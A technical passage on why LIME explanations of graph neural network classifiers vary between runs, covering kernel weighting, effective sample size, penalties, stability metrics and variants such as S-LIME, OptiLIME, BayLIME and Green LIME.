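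The second column shows the cause. With 100 samples, about one run in five contains no intact ring, so every output is 0 and so is every coefficient. The lime software avoids this by always including the original graph, but that graph contains all 36 edges, so it doesn't help identify which of them form the ring. If only one perturbed graph in a run has an intact ring, it also contains about 15 of the irrelevant edges. The regression can hardly distinguish these from the ring edges, and the next run will include a different 15.

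Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. The formula also shows that the noise comes from the part of the classifier that the surrogate fails to fit. If the edges' effects are additive, R² is 1 and every run gives the same coefficients, as long as there are enough samples to determine them.

An interaction in one part of a graph therefore adds noise to the coefficients of all edges. Suppose a classifier's output is the average of the ring classifier and a second function that gives 1 if edges 7 and 8 are both present or both absent, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, a linear surrogate can't express the second function at all, so all of that function's variance becomes noise. With 1,000 samples, the standard error rises from 0.0075 to 0.016, while the true coefficient of each ring edge falls by half, to 0.016. The ring was clearly visible before but is now barely distinguishable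 from noise, although the classifier still uses it in the same way.

The keep probability p also affects stability, and a value that makes one kind of edge easy to detect can make another kind unstable. With 1,000 samples drawn at p = 0.9, a ring edge has a coefficient of 0.59 and a standard error of 0.040, so the coefficient is about 15 times its standard error, up from four times at p = 0.5. For two interchangeable edges, the same change in p lowers the ratio from about 32 to less than 4.

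These figures for p = 0.9 come from a more careful calculation than the formula above. Away from p = 0.5, the formula can be wrong for edges that the classifier uses, because the surrogate's typical error depends on whether the edge is present. For the ring edges at p = 0.9, the formula gives 0.026, which is correct only for the irrelevant edges.

According to its documentation, the lime package returns no standard errors, but a user who keeps the outputs can estimate them with the formula without any further runs. The estimates would show, for instance, that the sign of a small coefficient is often meaningless. For an edge with a true coefficient of 0, two runs give opposite signs half the time. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out in *Green LIME* that a variable can count for a prediction in one run and against it in the next, depending on the sample size and the kernel width.

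### What weighting does to the sample

So far we have assumed that all samples have equal weight, but LIME's kernel can give all but a few of them almost no weight. Tan and colleagues identify this effect, together with the penalty, as the main source of instability.

Under the Euclidean kernel, as the previous section showed, weighting amounts to sampling with a higher keep probability. In their version of LIME, which draws samples at p = 0.5, the higher value is

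p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

Tan and colleagues' GLIME-Binomial method samples directly at this value and weights all samples equally. It approaches the same coefficients as weighted LIME but can need far fewer samples.

Their example has 20 components and σ = 0.25. Most samples lack about half the components and get a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a sample that lacks only one. Only about one sample in 50,000 lacks at most one component, so a run with 1,000 samples will rarely include one. The most complete graph in the run will typically lack three or four. Its weight is nine million times that of any graph with one more component missing, so one or a few graphs determine the fit.

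The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give roughly the same precision, and the usual estimate is (Σᵢ πᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ². Suppose a user wants to explain the 36-edge graph at p = 0.9 but draws samples at p = 0.5. Each present edge multiplies a sample's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each missing edge multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This factor averages 1, and its square averages (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. Each edge therefore reduces the effective share of the sample to 1/1.64 ≈ 0.61 of what it was, and 36 edges reduce it to 0.61³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

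| Keep probability to imitate | Kernel width σ | Effective share of the samples | Effective samples out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.57 | 24% | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 0.5% | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.002% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.000002% | 0.0001 |

A value below 1 means that a single graph usually carries most of the weight. For p = 0.9, the share is about 2 in 100 million, so matching 1,000 direct samples would take about 54 billion weighted ones, while the graph has only 69 billion perturbed versions in total. The share is so small because the sample doesn't contain graphs typical of p = 0.9. These lack three or four edges, whereas the most complete of 1,000 graphs drawn at p = 0.5 usually lacks eight or nine.

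The loss compounds with every edge, so it is much worse for large graphs. This may partly explain why Amoukou and Brunel find the kernel width especially hard to tune when there are many features. Drawing the samples at p = 0.9 from the start avoids the problem and requires changing one number in the code.

The kernel of Kasanishi and colleagues squares the number of missing edges, so no single keep probability reproduces it, but the same loss of effective samples can still occur. If a user removed each of the 36 edges with probability 1/2 and set σ = 6, the effective sample size would be about 5% of the number of samples drawn, and the explanation would mostly describe graphs that lack around 12 edges.

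### How many samples are enough

Tan and colleagues also derive how many samples guarantee that all the coefficients together are within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constant factors, the numbers for d components are

- weighted LIME: ε⁻² d⁹ 2⁸ᵈ e^(8/σ²) ln(4d/δ)
- GLIME-Binomial: ε⁻² d⁵ e^(4/σ²) ln(4d/δ)

The number of samples shown to be sufficient for LIME grows exponentially with the number of components, while the number for GLIME-Binomial does not, so the GLIME paper describes GLIME-Binomial's convergence as exponentially faster. But both numbers are only upper bounds on the samples needed, so comparing them doesn't prove how much the methods' convergence rates differ. The effective sample size is better evidence for the same conclusion.

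Bounds of this kind are also far too high to help in choosing a sample size. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui give a bound proportional to ε⁻² d⁷ e^(4/σ²) ln(8d/δ) for outputs between 0 and 1, with the cosine distance and no penalty. For 36 components, σ = 0.25, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4 × 10⁴³ samples, even without the constant factor. The standard error formula suggests that about 30,000 would be enough for the ring classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau prove a similar bound for text, with d⁹ and e^(10/σ²), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), and they acknowledge that it is poor when there are many words or the kernel is narrow.

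### The image experiments

Tan and colleagues tested the stability of LIME on 100 photographs from ImageNet, with ten seeds per photograph. They compared the top 20 patches between runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. At σ = 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. For one photograph, two runs with 16,384 samples each still scored below 0.4.

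A score of 0.4 means that two lists of 20 share about 11 entries. That is only slightly better than chance, since two random lists of 20 out of 40 patches would share ten on average and score about a third. LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues gave all samples equal weight, which supports their diagnosis. Removing the penalty but keeping the weights helped only a little, because the few samples with large weights can't determine all the coefficients.

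GLIME-Binomial did much better at the same width. In one comparison, it scored 0.952 with 128 samples and 0.998 with 1,024. But these scores are not good evidence that its explanations are useful. By the formula for p, each patch has about a one in nine million chance of being missing from a sample. For an image with 50 patches, the chance that even one patch is missing anywhere in 1,024 samples is only about 0.6%. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly all runs consisted of identical copies of the original image. Those runs would agree with each other but contain no information about which patches matter.

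The scores at larger widths are more informative. With 1,024 samples, GLIME-Binomial scored 0.772 at σ = 0.5, 0.725 at σ = 1 and 0.661 at σ = 5. At σ = 5, the keep probability is 0.51, so the method is almost the same as LIME without a kernel. The weights then cause hardly any loss, and the remaining error is the ordinary sampling error described in the first part of this section. Tan and colleagues also found that removing the weights or the penalty made little difference to LIME at σ = 1 and σ = 5.

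### Which kernel the software uses

How much of this applies to a given LIME explanation depends on the distance measure it uses. Tan and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues recommended for images, according to SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*. But the image explainer in the lime package uses cosine distance by default, although its documentation also describes the image kernel as taking Euclidean distances.

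| Setting | Distance | Kernel width | Samples | Weight of a graph that has lost 18 of 36 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lime, images | Cosine | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| lime, text | Cosine, multiplied by 100 | 25 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| lime, tables | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 5,000 | 0.64 |
| Tan and colleagues, narrowest kernel | Euclidean | 0.25 | up to 16,384 | 10⁻¹²⁵ |

The cosine distance is normalised, so it never exceeds 1 however many edges a graph has. For the graph with 36 edges, the default image kernel leaves about 93% of the samples effective. The default kernel width for tables has much the same effect because it grows with the number of columns. If the columns record which edges are present, a graph that has lost half its edges always gets a weight of 0.64. The default kernels waste few samples because they give graphs close to the original only slightly more weight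 than others, so users of the package do not by default get the instability that Tan and colleagues found at σ = 0.25.

Descriptions of the default widths are not always reliable. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives the width for tables as √(0.75d), which is 5.2 for d = 36 columns, while the package documentation gives 0.75√d, which is 4.5. This discrepancy hardly matters, but the difference in scale between the text and image explainers does. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that the text explainer multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25 for images. If someone used the image explainer's 0.25 in the text explainer, a graph missing one of its 36 edges would get a weight of 0.00000016.

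This is a real risk for graphs, because the LIME package has explainers for images, text and tables but not for graphs. Its regression code works on any perturbed data, but the user has to supply the distances and the kernel. The combination that fails is the natural one to choose, with the number of missing edges or its square root as the distance and a copied width of 0.25. Xplique's default is a Euclidean distance with a width of 45, and DEEL-AI also warns in the documentation that all the similarities may be close to 0 unless the width is adapted to the size of the input.

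The explainer used also affects which graphs LIME samples. LIME's text explainer first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. If a graph explainer removed edges this way, the ring would be intact in about 119 of 1,000 samples, compared with about 16 if each edge is kept with probability 1/2. Two programs can therefore differ greatly in stability even with the same number of samples and the same kernel.

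### When the penalty takes over

The software sets the strength of the ridge penalty, λ, to 1 regardless of how much weight the samples have. If W is the total weight and the edges are independent, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by approximately

W p(1 − p) / (W p(1 − p) + λ)

where p is the keep probability after weighting. For 1,000 samples with the default image kernel, W is about 500, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%. At p = 0.5, it would halve them if W were 4.

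With a narrow Euclidean kernel, W can be far smaller than that. If 5,000 samples drawn at p = 0.5 are weighted to match sampling at p = 0.9, their total weight averages about 0.000003, not counting the original graph. The penalty then shrinks a ring coefficient of 0.59 to less than one millionth. The surrogate becomes almost constant, which explains why Tan and colleagues found an R² close to 0 for LIME at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The software still ranks these tiny coefficients, and a plot that scales its bars to the largest one looks normal.

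*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* makes the same point about tables, where the penalty starts to matter as the width gets smaller. Direct sampling solves this problem too, since every sample has a weight of 1 and W equals the number of samples.

A lasso penalty, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, subtracts an amount from each coefficient and sets it to zero if nothing is left. Under the same assumptions, this amount is

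λ / (2W p(1 − p))

For 1,000 equally weighted samples at p = 0.5, the lasso shrinks each coefficient by λ/500. With λ = 10, that is 0.02, so a ring coefficient of 0.031 shrinks to 0.011 on average. With 100 samples and the same λ, the reduction is 0.2, which would normally remove the entire ring from the explanation. A value of λ from one paper is therefore of little use without the number of samples and the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg also expect penalties to make LIME more likely to miss features by giving them a coefficient of 0.

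The lasso can make reruns look more different than they are. If a coefficient is close to the cut-off, small random changes determine whether the edge appears in the explanation. In the example with 1,000 samples, the cut-off at λ = 15.6 equals the true ring coefficient, so each ring edge would be missing from about half of the runs.

Penalties also dominate the fit when there are more components than samples, even if all weights are 1. For n samples and d independent components with p = 0.5, even a weak ridge penalty then shrinks the true coefficients to about n/d of their size on average. With 5,000 samples and the 9,900 possible edges of a directed brain network, about half of each true coefficient remains. The regression spreads the rest over other edges that happened to be present in the same samples, and these edges change with the seed.

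### Random variation and other disagreements

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ for reasons other than the random seed. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) distinguish three sources of uncertainty: random sampling, the choice of settings such as sample size and sampling range, and differences in how plausible the explanations are from one input to another. Only random sampling affects whether reruns agree, and taking more samples reduces that uncertainty but not the other two.

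One experiment used artificial data with eight features and a decision tree that divided the inputs into six regions. In each region, the label depended on only three of the features. LIME was run 100 times on one input per region to explain a random forest trained on the data. The top three features differed between runs. More seriously, LIME mostly chose the features that divide the data into regions, not those that determine the label within the region. This was especially clear in three of the six regions.

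When Zhang and colleagues reduced the sampling range by a factor of ten for an input in one of those three, LIME found the correct local features. The smaller range also helped when they replaced the random forest with a gradient boosting model, but one of the dividing features still appeared. They conclude that a wide range reveals global structure and a narrow one reveals local structure, so users should choose the range deliberately. For a graph, raising the keep probability is equivalent to narrowing the range, but only up to a point, because the smallest possible change is to remove a whole edge.

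Settings can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. In a text example by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a kernel width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The sign also depends on p in the chain a–b–c, where the classifier outputs 1 if node b has an even number of edges. With unlimited samples, each edge's coefficient is 2p − 1, which is negative for p below 0.5 and positive above it. Drawing more samples will therefore not reconcile two people whose values of p lie on opposite sides of 0.5. At exactly p = 0.5, the true coefficient is 0, and the sign is random in every run. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is then 0.032, so noise alone produces coefficients as large as those of the ring edges.

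Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which reruns agree. In one, a text classifier with 92% accuracy classified posts as being about electronics or cryptography. For one post, LIME chose the same three relevant words in all 100 runs, including "crypto". For another, few of the words it chose most often were informative. The classifier may be at fault rather than LIME, but rerunning LIME can't show which.

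In another experiment, they trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. LIME chose largely the same five features in 50 runs on each of two defendants, among them age, race and number of prior offences. Zhang and colleagues call these explanations trustworthy, partly because the runs agree and because the two defendants have the same top features. Neither kind of agreement tests whether the random forest relies on those features, so the evidence does not justify that conclusion. Agreement between runs is also less surprising here than it would be for a graph. They used only about a dozen columns of the data, so LIME had far fewer coefficients to estimate than for a molecule with 36 bonds.

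## Measuring and reducing instability

The simplest way to measure how much chance affects an explanation is to recompute it with a different random seed. Researchers also compare explanations of slightly altered inputs and of retrained networks, and often use "stability" for all three comparisons. Each comparison detects a different problem, and drawing more samples reduces only the variation between seeds.

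### Three tests

| Test | What changes | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New seed for the explainer | Only LIME's random samples | Too few effective samples, or edges whose true coefficients are almost equal |
| Slightly altered graph | A few edges or features, while the prediction stays the same | The classifier or LIME reacts strongly to a minor change |
| Retrained classifier | The network's random starting weights, and so its final parameters | Equally accurate networks rely on different parts of the graph |

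Only rerunning LIME with a new random seed isolates its sampling noise. Comparing these runs can't reveal a bias they all share, such as the zero coefficients for the chain with the even-number rule.

To test LIME's stability, a chemist might add a small side chain to a molecule, far from the ring that decides the network's prediction, and check whether LIME still ranks the ring's bonds first. If it doesn't, LIME may be at fault, but the network may also process the two molecules differently, in which case the explanation should change. The instability score of Agarwal and colleagues therefore counts only altered graphs that the network processes much like the original.

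Retraining tests whether an explanation reflects the task or only one network. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared text classifiers that differed only in their training seed and found that the 20% of items LIME ranked highest varied between them. For GNNs that label nodes, *GRAFT* compared the features selected for networks trained with different seeds. The overlap (Jaccard index) ranged from 0.11 to 1.00, depending on the dataset and the type of network. These differences matter to someone who hopes to learn what makes molecules mutagenic, but a chemist who wants to know why one deployed network flagged a molecule can ignore them.

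LIME's sampling noise also affects any comparison of two graphs or two networks. For the ring classifier at a keep probability of 0.5 and 1,000 samples, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.0075, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0106. Even if nothing has changed, one difference in 20 will exceed 0.021, which is two thirds of a ring edge's true coefficient. A user who alters the graph and sees a coefficient move by 0.015 therefore can't tell whether the alteration or sampling noise caused the move.

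Training several networks and explaining each one several times separates the effects. The spread among runs on one network is LIME's noise, and the networks differ only if their averages lie further apart than this noise can account for. Published experiments often vary only one of the two seeds or vary both together. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* reports that earlier studies trained a single GNN and ran the explainer with ten seeds. It instead trains a new GNN for each of its ten seeds, which gives a fairer average but mixes the two kinds of variation in the spread.

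None of these tests protects against deliberate manipulation, because a developer can build a classifier whose explanations are both stable and misleading.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose two runs rank six edges as follows.

| Edge | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 6 |

The Jaccard index compares the sets of edges selected in different runs. If one run selects edges A, B and C and another selects A, B and D, they share two of the four distinct edges, so the index is 0.5.

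Spearman's correlation compares the whole rankings. With d for the difference between an edge's two ranks and n for the number of edges, it is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Four edges differ by one rank each, so Σ d² is 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The two runs look almost identical by this measure but rather different by the Jaccard index. If run 2 had kept A, B and C in order and reversed the last three edges, the Jaccard index would be 1 and Spearman's correlation only 0.77.

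When a graph has many irrelevant edges, Spearman's correlation can greatly understate how consistently LIME identifies the important ones. Suppose that every run ranks the six ring edges in the top six places and the other thirty edges below them, with random order within each group. The expected correlation between two such runs is only 0.42, although both identify the ring perfectly. The Jaccard index for the top six would be 1. For the top five it would usually be lower, because each run leaves out a random ring edge. *LEMON* (2021), a paper on explaining which database records match, gives the general reason that small changes in importance can move a feature into or out of a top-K list.

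Kendall's W extends the comparison of rankings to any number of runs, and *BayLIME* (2020) uses it to measure the consistency of LIME. If the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of m runs is r and there are no ties, then

W = (1 + (m − 1) r) / m

In the example, W is 0.94. W can range from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings from m runs give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.5 for two runs and 0.1 for ten, so values from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

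Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. The variables stability index (VSI) is the percentage of selected variables that two runs share, averaged over all pairs of runs. For the top three edges in the example, it is 67. Random lists also score above zero on this index. In the paper's test on loan data, where each explanation listed seven of 20 variables, random lists would have scored 35.

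The coefficients stability index (CSI) measures how well the coefficients agree across runs. For each variable, it takes the runs that selected it, computes a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in each, and calculates the share of pairs whose intervals overlap. The index is the average of these shares over the variables, expressed as a percentage.

A high CSI is weak evidence that the coefficients vary little between runs. Two correct 95% intervals for the same quantity overlap about 99% of the time, however wide they are. If all samples carry equal weight, the CSI should therefore be close to 100 with either 100 or 10,000 samples, even though the coefficients vary ten times as much with 100. The index falls when the intervals are too narrow. This happens when the kernel gives most samples little weight, because the formula that Visani and colleagues use for the intervals in effect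 counts every sample in full. If the effective sample size is only a quarter of the actual one, the intervals are half as wide as they should be, and the CSI drops to about 83. The CSI is therefore useful for detecting a badly chosen kernel, but a coefficient's standard deviation across runs is a more direct measure of how much it varies.

### What a fixed seed hides

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the random seed, or sampling deterministically, to make LIME consistent. Fixing the seed only hides the disagreement between runs, because the explanation still depends on one arbitrary set of perturbed graphs.

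Reordering a graph's list of edges while keeping the same seed is an easy way to expose this instability. LIME assigns its random digits by position in the list, so reordering gives each edge different digits. The graph is the same, but the explanation changes about as much as it would with a new seed.

A deterministic method can also be arbitrary. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied molecules with interchangeable parts, whose edges get exactly equal scores from gradient-based explainers. If the cut-off for the top edges falls between tied edges, only some of them can be reported. When the researchers broke ties by the order of the edge list, the average Jaccard index between runs was 1.00, entirely because the sorting routine picked the same edges each time. When they broke ties at random, it was 0.80, although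 the explanations were equally good.

Fixing the seed helps when comparing two conditions, because both explanations then use the same random draws and most of the noise cancels. Researchers must also measure how much the explanation changes between seeds, a baseline that Patel (2026) calls the seed-noise floor in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*.

Patel's study used tabular data rather than graphs. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then left it unchanged. Before giving the data to the forest, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel ran LIME five times on each of the same 120 predictions under all six schemes and with the exact age, using 5,000 samples per run.

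With the exact age, changing only the random seed shifted the coefficient for age by a median of 0.0022. Grouping ages into bands shifted it by more than this under only two of the six schemes, both with three bands. The largest median shift was 0.0073, about three times the shift from changing the seed. Under three of the other schemes, the shift was clearly smaller than the difference between two runs that differed only in seed. Without the seed comparison, the shifts under all six schemes would have looked like effects of banding.

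The median R² of the local fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, including under the scheme that changed the age coefficient most. A surrogate can fit equally well with different coefficients, so a constant R² doesn't mean that an explanation is unchanged.

Comparisons of LIME rankings should account for the seeds used. The median Spearman correlation was at least 0.986 between explanations with exact and banded ages, against 0.944 between two runs with exact ages. The first correlation was higher because that comparison used the same seed on both sides, while the second used different seeds. Banding did not make LIME more stable. A correlation of 0.944 is also good agreement for the 12 features in this dataset, and the median overlap of the top three features between reruns was 100%.

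Patel found that KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was about five times less noisy than LIME after adjusting for scale. But KernelSHAP used 60,000 evaluations (1,500 combinations of features, each with 40 sets of replacement values), while LIME used 5,000.

### Evidence from graph classifiers

No sizeable study appears to have rerun LIME on trained graph classifiers and measured how well the runs agree. The calculations for the ring classifier predict what such a study should find, but they assume an idealised classifier. The experiments that did include reruns mostly concern images, tabular data or other explanation methods.

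The closest match is Jena and colleagues' test of QGraphLIME, in which the surrogates serve as reruns. In wheel graphs, where one hub joins all the nodes of a ring, every surrogate ranked the hub among the most important nodes. In graphs made of two connected wheels, on average only 24% of surrogates ranked each hub that highly with the L1 penalty, and 18% with the group penalty. This fits the expectation that joint effects make explanations less stable. However, the graphs were tiny, and some of the variation came from quantum measurement. The low percentages are also hard to reconcile with the same paper's accuracy results, in which the two hubs were the top two nodes in 90% of cases.

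There is more evidence about GNNExplainer, which has no surrogate and instead uses gradient descent to learn which edges and features to keep. Xu, Tao and Tan cite a 2024 benchmark of GNN explainers in which the Jaccard index between runs was near 0.5. In their own tests, symmetry accounted for only 0.4% of the disagreeing pairs of GNNExplainer runs, so most of its instability must have other causes.

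Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained three types of GNN to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose edges are placed at random, from Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow node by node as new nodes tend to connect to those that already have many edges. Each node had four features: its degree, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are joined to each other), the average degree of its neighbours, and its core number (how deep it sits in the densely connected part of the graph). All the GNNs reached 100% accuracy, but the importance that GNNExplainer assigned to the features varied with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the size of the internal vectors and the random seed. The same happened when the GNNs classified randomised versions of four real networks, such as the connections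 between US airports.

The study did not test LIME, and its new seeds also changed the classifier's starting weights. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that the variation could therefore come from GNNExplainer, from networks that had learned different solutions, or from both. Rerunning GNNExplainer on one saved network would have separated the two sources.

They also object that the explanations often did not rank degree as the most important feature, although the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degrees. This objection is weaker. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph adds three edges, practically every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy from core numbers alone, and an explanation that ranked them first would then be correct.

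*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) measured a seed-noise floor for another graph explainer on 20 graphs per dataset. According to the paper, the standard deviations give only the order of magnitude of the noise because so few seeds were used.

Image experiments suggest that LIME's stability depends heavily on the choice of components. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, using nine ways of dividing the pages into regions. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.98 for a plain grid of 16 squares, but only 0.43 for Quickshift, a standard method that groups similar pixels. When they combined blocks of text with increasingly fine grids, the correlation fell steadily from 0.88 to 0.62. Finer grids add coefficients to estimate and regions with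 almost no effect, either of which would lower the correlation.

For a molecule, the equivalent choice is between single bonds and larger groups such as rings. Larger groups should make reruns agree better, but they can also hide which bond matters. Here too, better local fit did not mean greater stability. Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC (0.39 against 0.22), another method of grouping pixels, but its runs agreed much less (0.43 against 0.79).

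### Adding samples until the order settles

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features with the lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. The evidence is again from tabular data, and from a single input.

Their remedy, S-LIME, increases the sample size until a rerun would probably select the same features in the same order. It uses a version of the lasso that adds features one by one. At each step, the feature most strongly correlated with the surrogate's remaining error comes next. Let c₁ and c₂ be the estimated correlations of the two best candidates with that error. S-LIME accepts the better candidate if

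c₁ − c₂ > Z √(2s² / n)

where s²/n is the estimated variance of the difference and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because the current run and the imagined rerun both have sampling error. If the test fails, S-LIME computes the value Z′ that the data would have satisfied and starts again with

n′ = n (Z / Z′)²

samples. With 1,000 samples and Z′ = 0.8, for example, it would need about 4,200.

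This concentrates the samples where the decision is close, but no number of samples can break a true tie. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the number of samples, and once S-LIME reaches the cap, it continues without the test. Ties are common on graphs. In the ring example, the first two candidates are normally two ring edges with identical true correlations, so S-LIME would almost always reach its cap at the first step, even though it doesn't matter which ring edge comes first. The problem also arises in real data. According to Xu, Tao and Tan, 93% of the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset have interchangeable atoms.

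A better test for graphs would ignore the order within the list and check only whether the last edge on the list can be separated from the first edge left out. For the ring and a list of six, about 680 samples would be enough to separate a ring edge from one given irrelevant edge at p = 0.5. Separating it from whichever of the thirty irrelevant edges scores highest by chance would take more samples. For a list of five, the cut-off falls between two ring edges, so the test should report a tie.

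### Choosing a kernel width for stability

Another way to stabilize the coefficients is to widen the kernel, so that more samples count towards the fit. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) showed on a smooth curve with one input variable that a wider kernel raised the CSI but lowered R². A narrow kernel covers a short stretch of the curve, which a straight line fits well but which contains few samples.

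OptiLIME lets the user choose the lowest acceptable R², T, and looks for the widest kernel that reaches it. The search maximises a score that equals R² below T and 2T − R² above it, so the score peaks where R² equals T. Because R² varies from run to run, the method uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new width using a statistical model of the score. In the example with T = 0.9, it tried 20 random widths and then 40 chosen this way. It also worked for a model that uses 79 medical variables to predict the risk of death. In both cases, small changes to an input make sense.

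For graphs, the trade-off between fit and stability can disappear, because edges are either present or absent and there is no smooth curve for a narrower kernel to approximate better. For the classifier that needs only one of two edges, R² is at most 0.67 and falls as the kernel narrows. The widest kernel is therefore best for both fit and stability, and no width reaches a target of 0.9. For the ring, however, R² rises as the kernel narrows, reaching 0.9 at a keep probability of about 0.96.

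But if LIME samples with a keep probability of 0.5, a handful of the 5,000 graphs carry nearly all the weight long before that point. A surrogate with 37 coefficients can fit so few graphs almost perfectly, whatever the classifier does, so R² is very high and the search stops at a width where the coefficients are mostly noise. Sampling at the desired keep probability, as GLIME does, and computing R² on fresh graphs would avoid this.

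### Deterministic, Bayesian and designed variants

DLIME removes the randomness by using real training examples near the input as samples, which it finds by clustering and a nearest-neighbour search. According to both papers by Visani and co-workers, the surrogate may fit badly where training examples are scarce. DLIME is also hard to apply to graphs such as molecules, because a string of zeros and ones can describe a copy of the explained molecule with some bonds missing but not a different molecule from the training set. However, it could work for brain networks that all share the same nodes.

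*BayLIME* replaces the ridge regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the samples with prior beliefs about the coefficients. This is meant to make explanations more consistent without using more samples, since running the classifier takes up most of LIME's time. Each coefficient is an average of its prior value and the estimate from the samples, weighted by the inverse of their variances. Suppose a chemist expects a bond to have a coefficient of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a run with 100 samples has a standard error of 0.03. The prior then gets 90% of the weight and the samples 10%. The coefficient varies only a tenth as much between runs, mainly because each run repeats what the chemist already believed. The result can be more accurate if the prior is good, but its stability is not evidence about the classifier. A user can check how much the result depends on the prior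 by running the method with a different one.

Stadler and colleagues developed Green LIME for tabular data and models that predict a number, mainly to save energy by running the explained model less often. It chooses samples by optimal experimental design instead of at random. A D-optimal design picks the samples that maximise the determinant of XᵀWX, where X has one row per sample and W contains the kernel weights. If a linear model is correct apart from random noise, this minimises the joint uncertainty of the coefficients.

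A surrogate's errors on a graph classifier come mostly from interactions between edges, and a small design can turn these errors into a bias that every run repeats. For 36 edges and equal weights, a standard D-optimal design has 40 graphs. It can include the original, and each edge is present in exactly 20 of them. If no other graph in the design contains the whole ring, the ring classifier outputs 1 for the original and 0 for the other 39. Every edge then gets the coefficient 1/20, so the explanation is identical on every run but doesn't distinguish the ring's edges from the others. Larger designs can account for interactions between pairs of edges, but the ring involves six edges at once. Shuffling the edges among the columns of the design and recomputing the explanation would reveal the problem, for the same reason that reordering the edge list exposes a fixed seed.

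### Averaging over runs

Averaging the coefficients of R independent runs divides their standard error by √R. Ten runs of 500 samples therefore give about the same precision as one run of 5,000, with the same number of classifier calls. Separate runs also show how much the coefficients vary from run to run. A user who already has 5,000 samples can split them into ten batches and fit a surrogate to each without calling the classifier again. They can then report each edge's average coefficient with its standard error, which is the standard deviation across batches divided by √10.

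Each batch needs enough samples. A surrogate with 37 coefficients is unreliable when fitted to only 50 graphs, and averaging does not remove bias from the penalty. With the earlier lasso penalty of λ = 10, a run with 100 samples usually drops the ring edges. The average of 50 such runs will miss the ring too, whereas a single run with all 5,000 samples shrinks the coefficients by only 0.004.

Users can also report how often each edge appeared in the list, as QGraphLIME does. Ten runs give only a rough figure, since an edge with a true frequency of 50% will typically come out between 34% and 66%. With 100 runs, the typical error falls to five percentage points. If two edges are interchangeable, both may appear in about half of the lists no matter how many samples each run uses, so a frequency of 50% doesn't by itself mean that an edge is doubtful. The average coefficients help distinguish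 interchangeable edges from irrelevant ones, because those of interchangeable edges converge to the same clearly non-zero value, while those of irrelevant edges converge to 0.

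## Do the highlighted edges drive the prediction?

LIME can return the same edges in a hundred reruns even if the classifier hardly uses those edges. Researchers check for this in three main ways. Removal tests delete the highlighted edges and measure how far the output falls. Sufficiency tests keep only those edges and measure how much of the original output remains. Planted-pattern tests use graphs with a known motif and measure how much of the motif the explanation includes. All three can give a poor explanation a high score.

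### Removing and keeping the highlighted edges

For a classifier f, a graph G and a set S of highlighted edges, the usual scores are

fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

fidelity− = f(G) − f(S alone)

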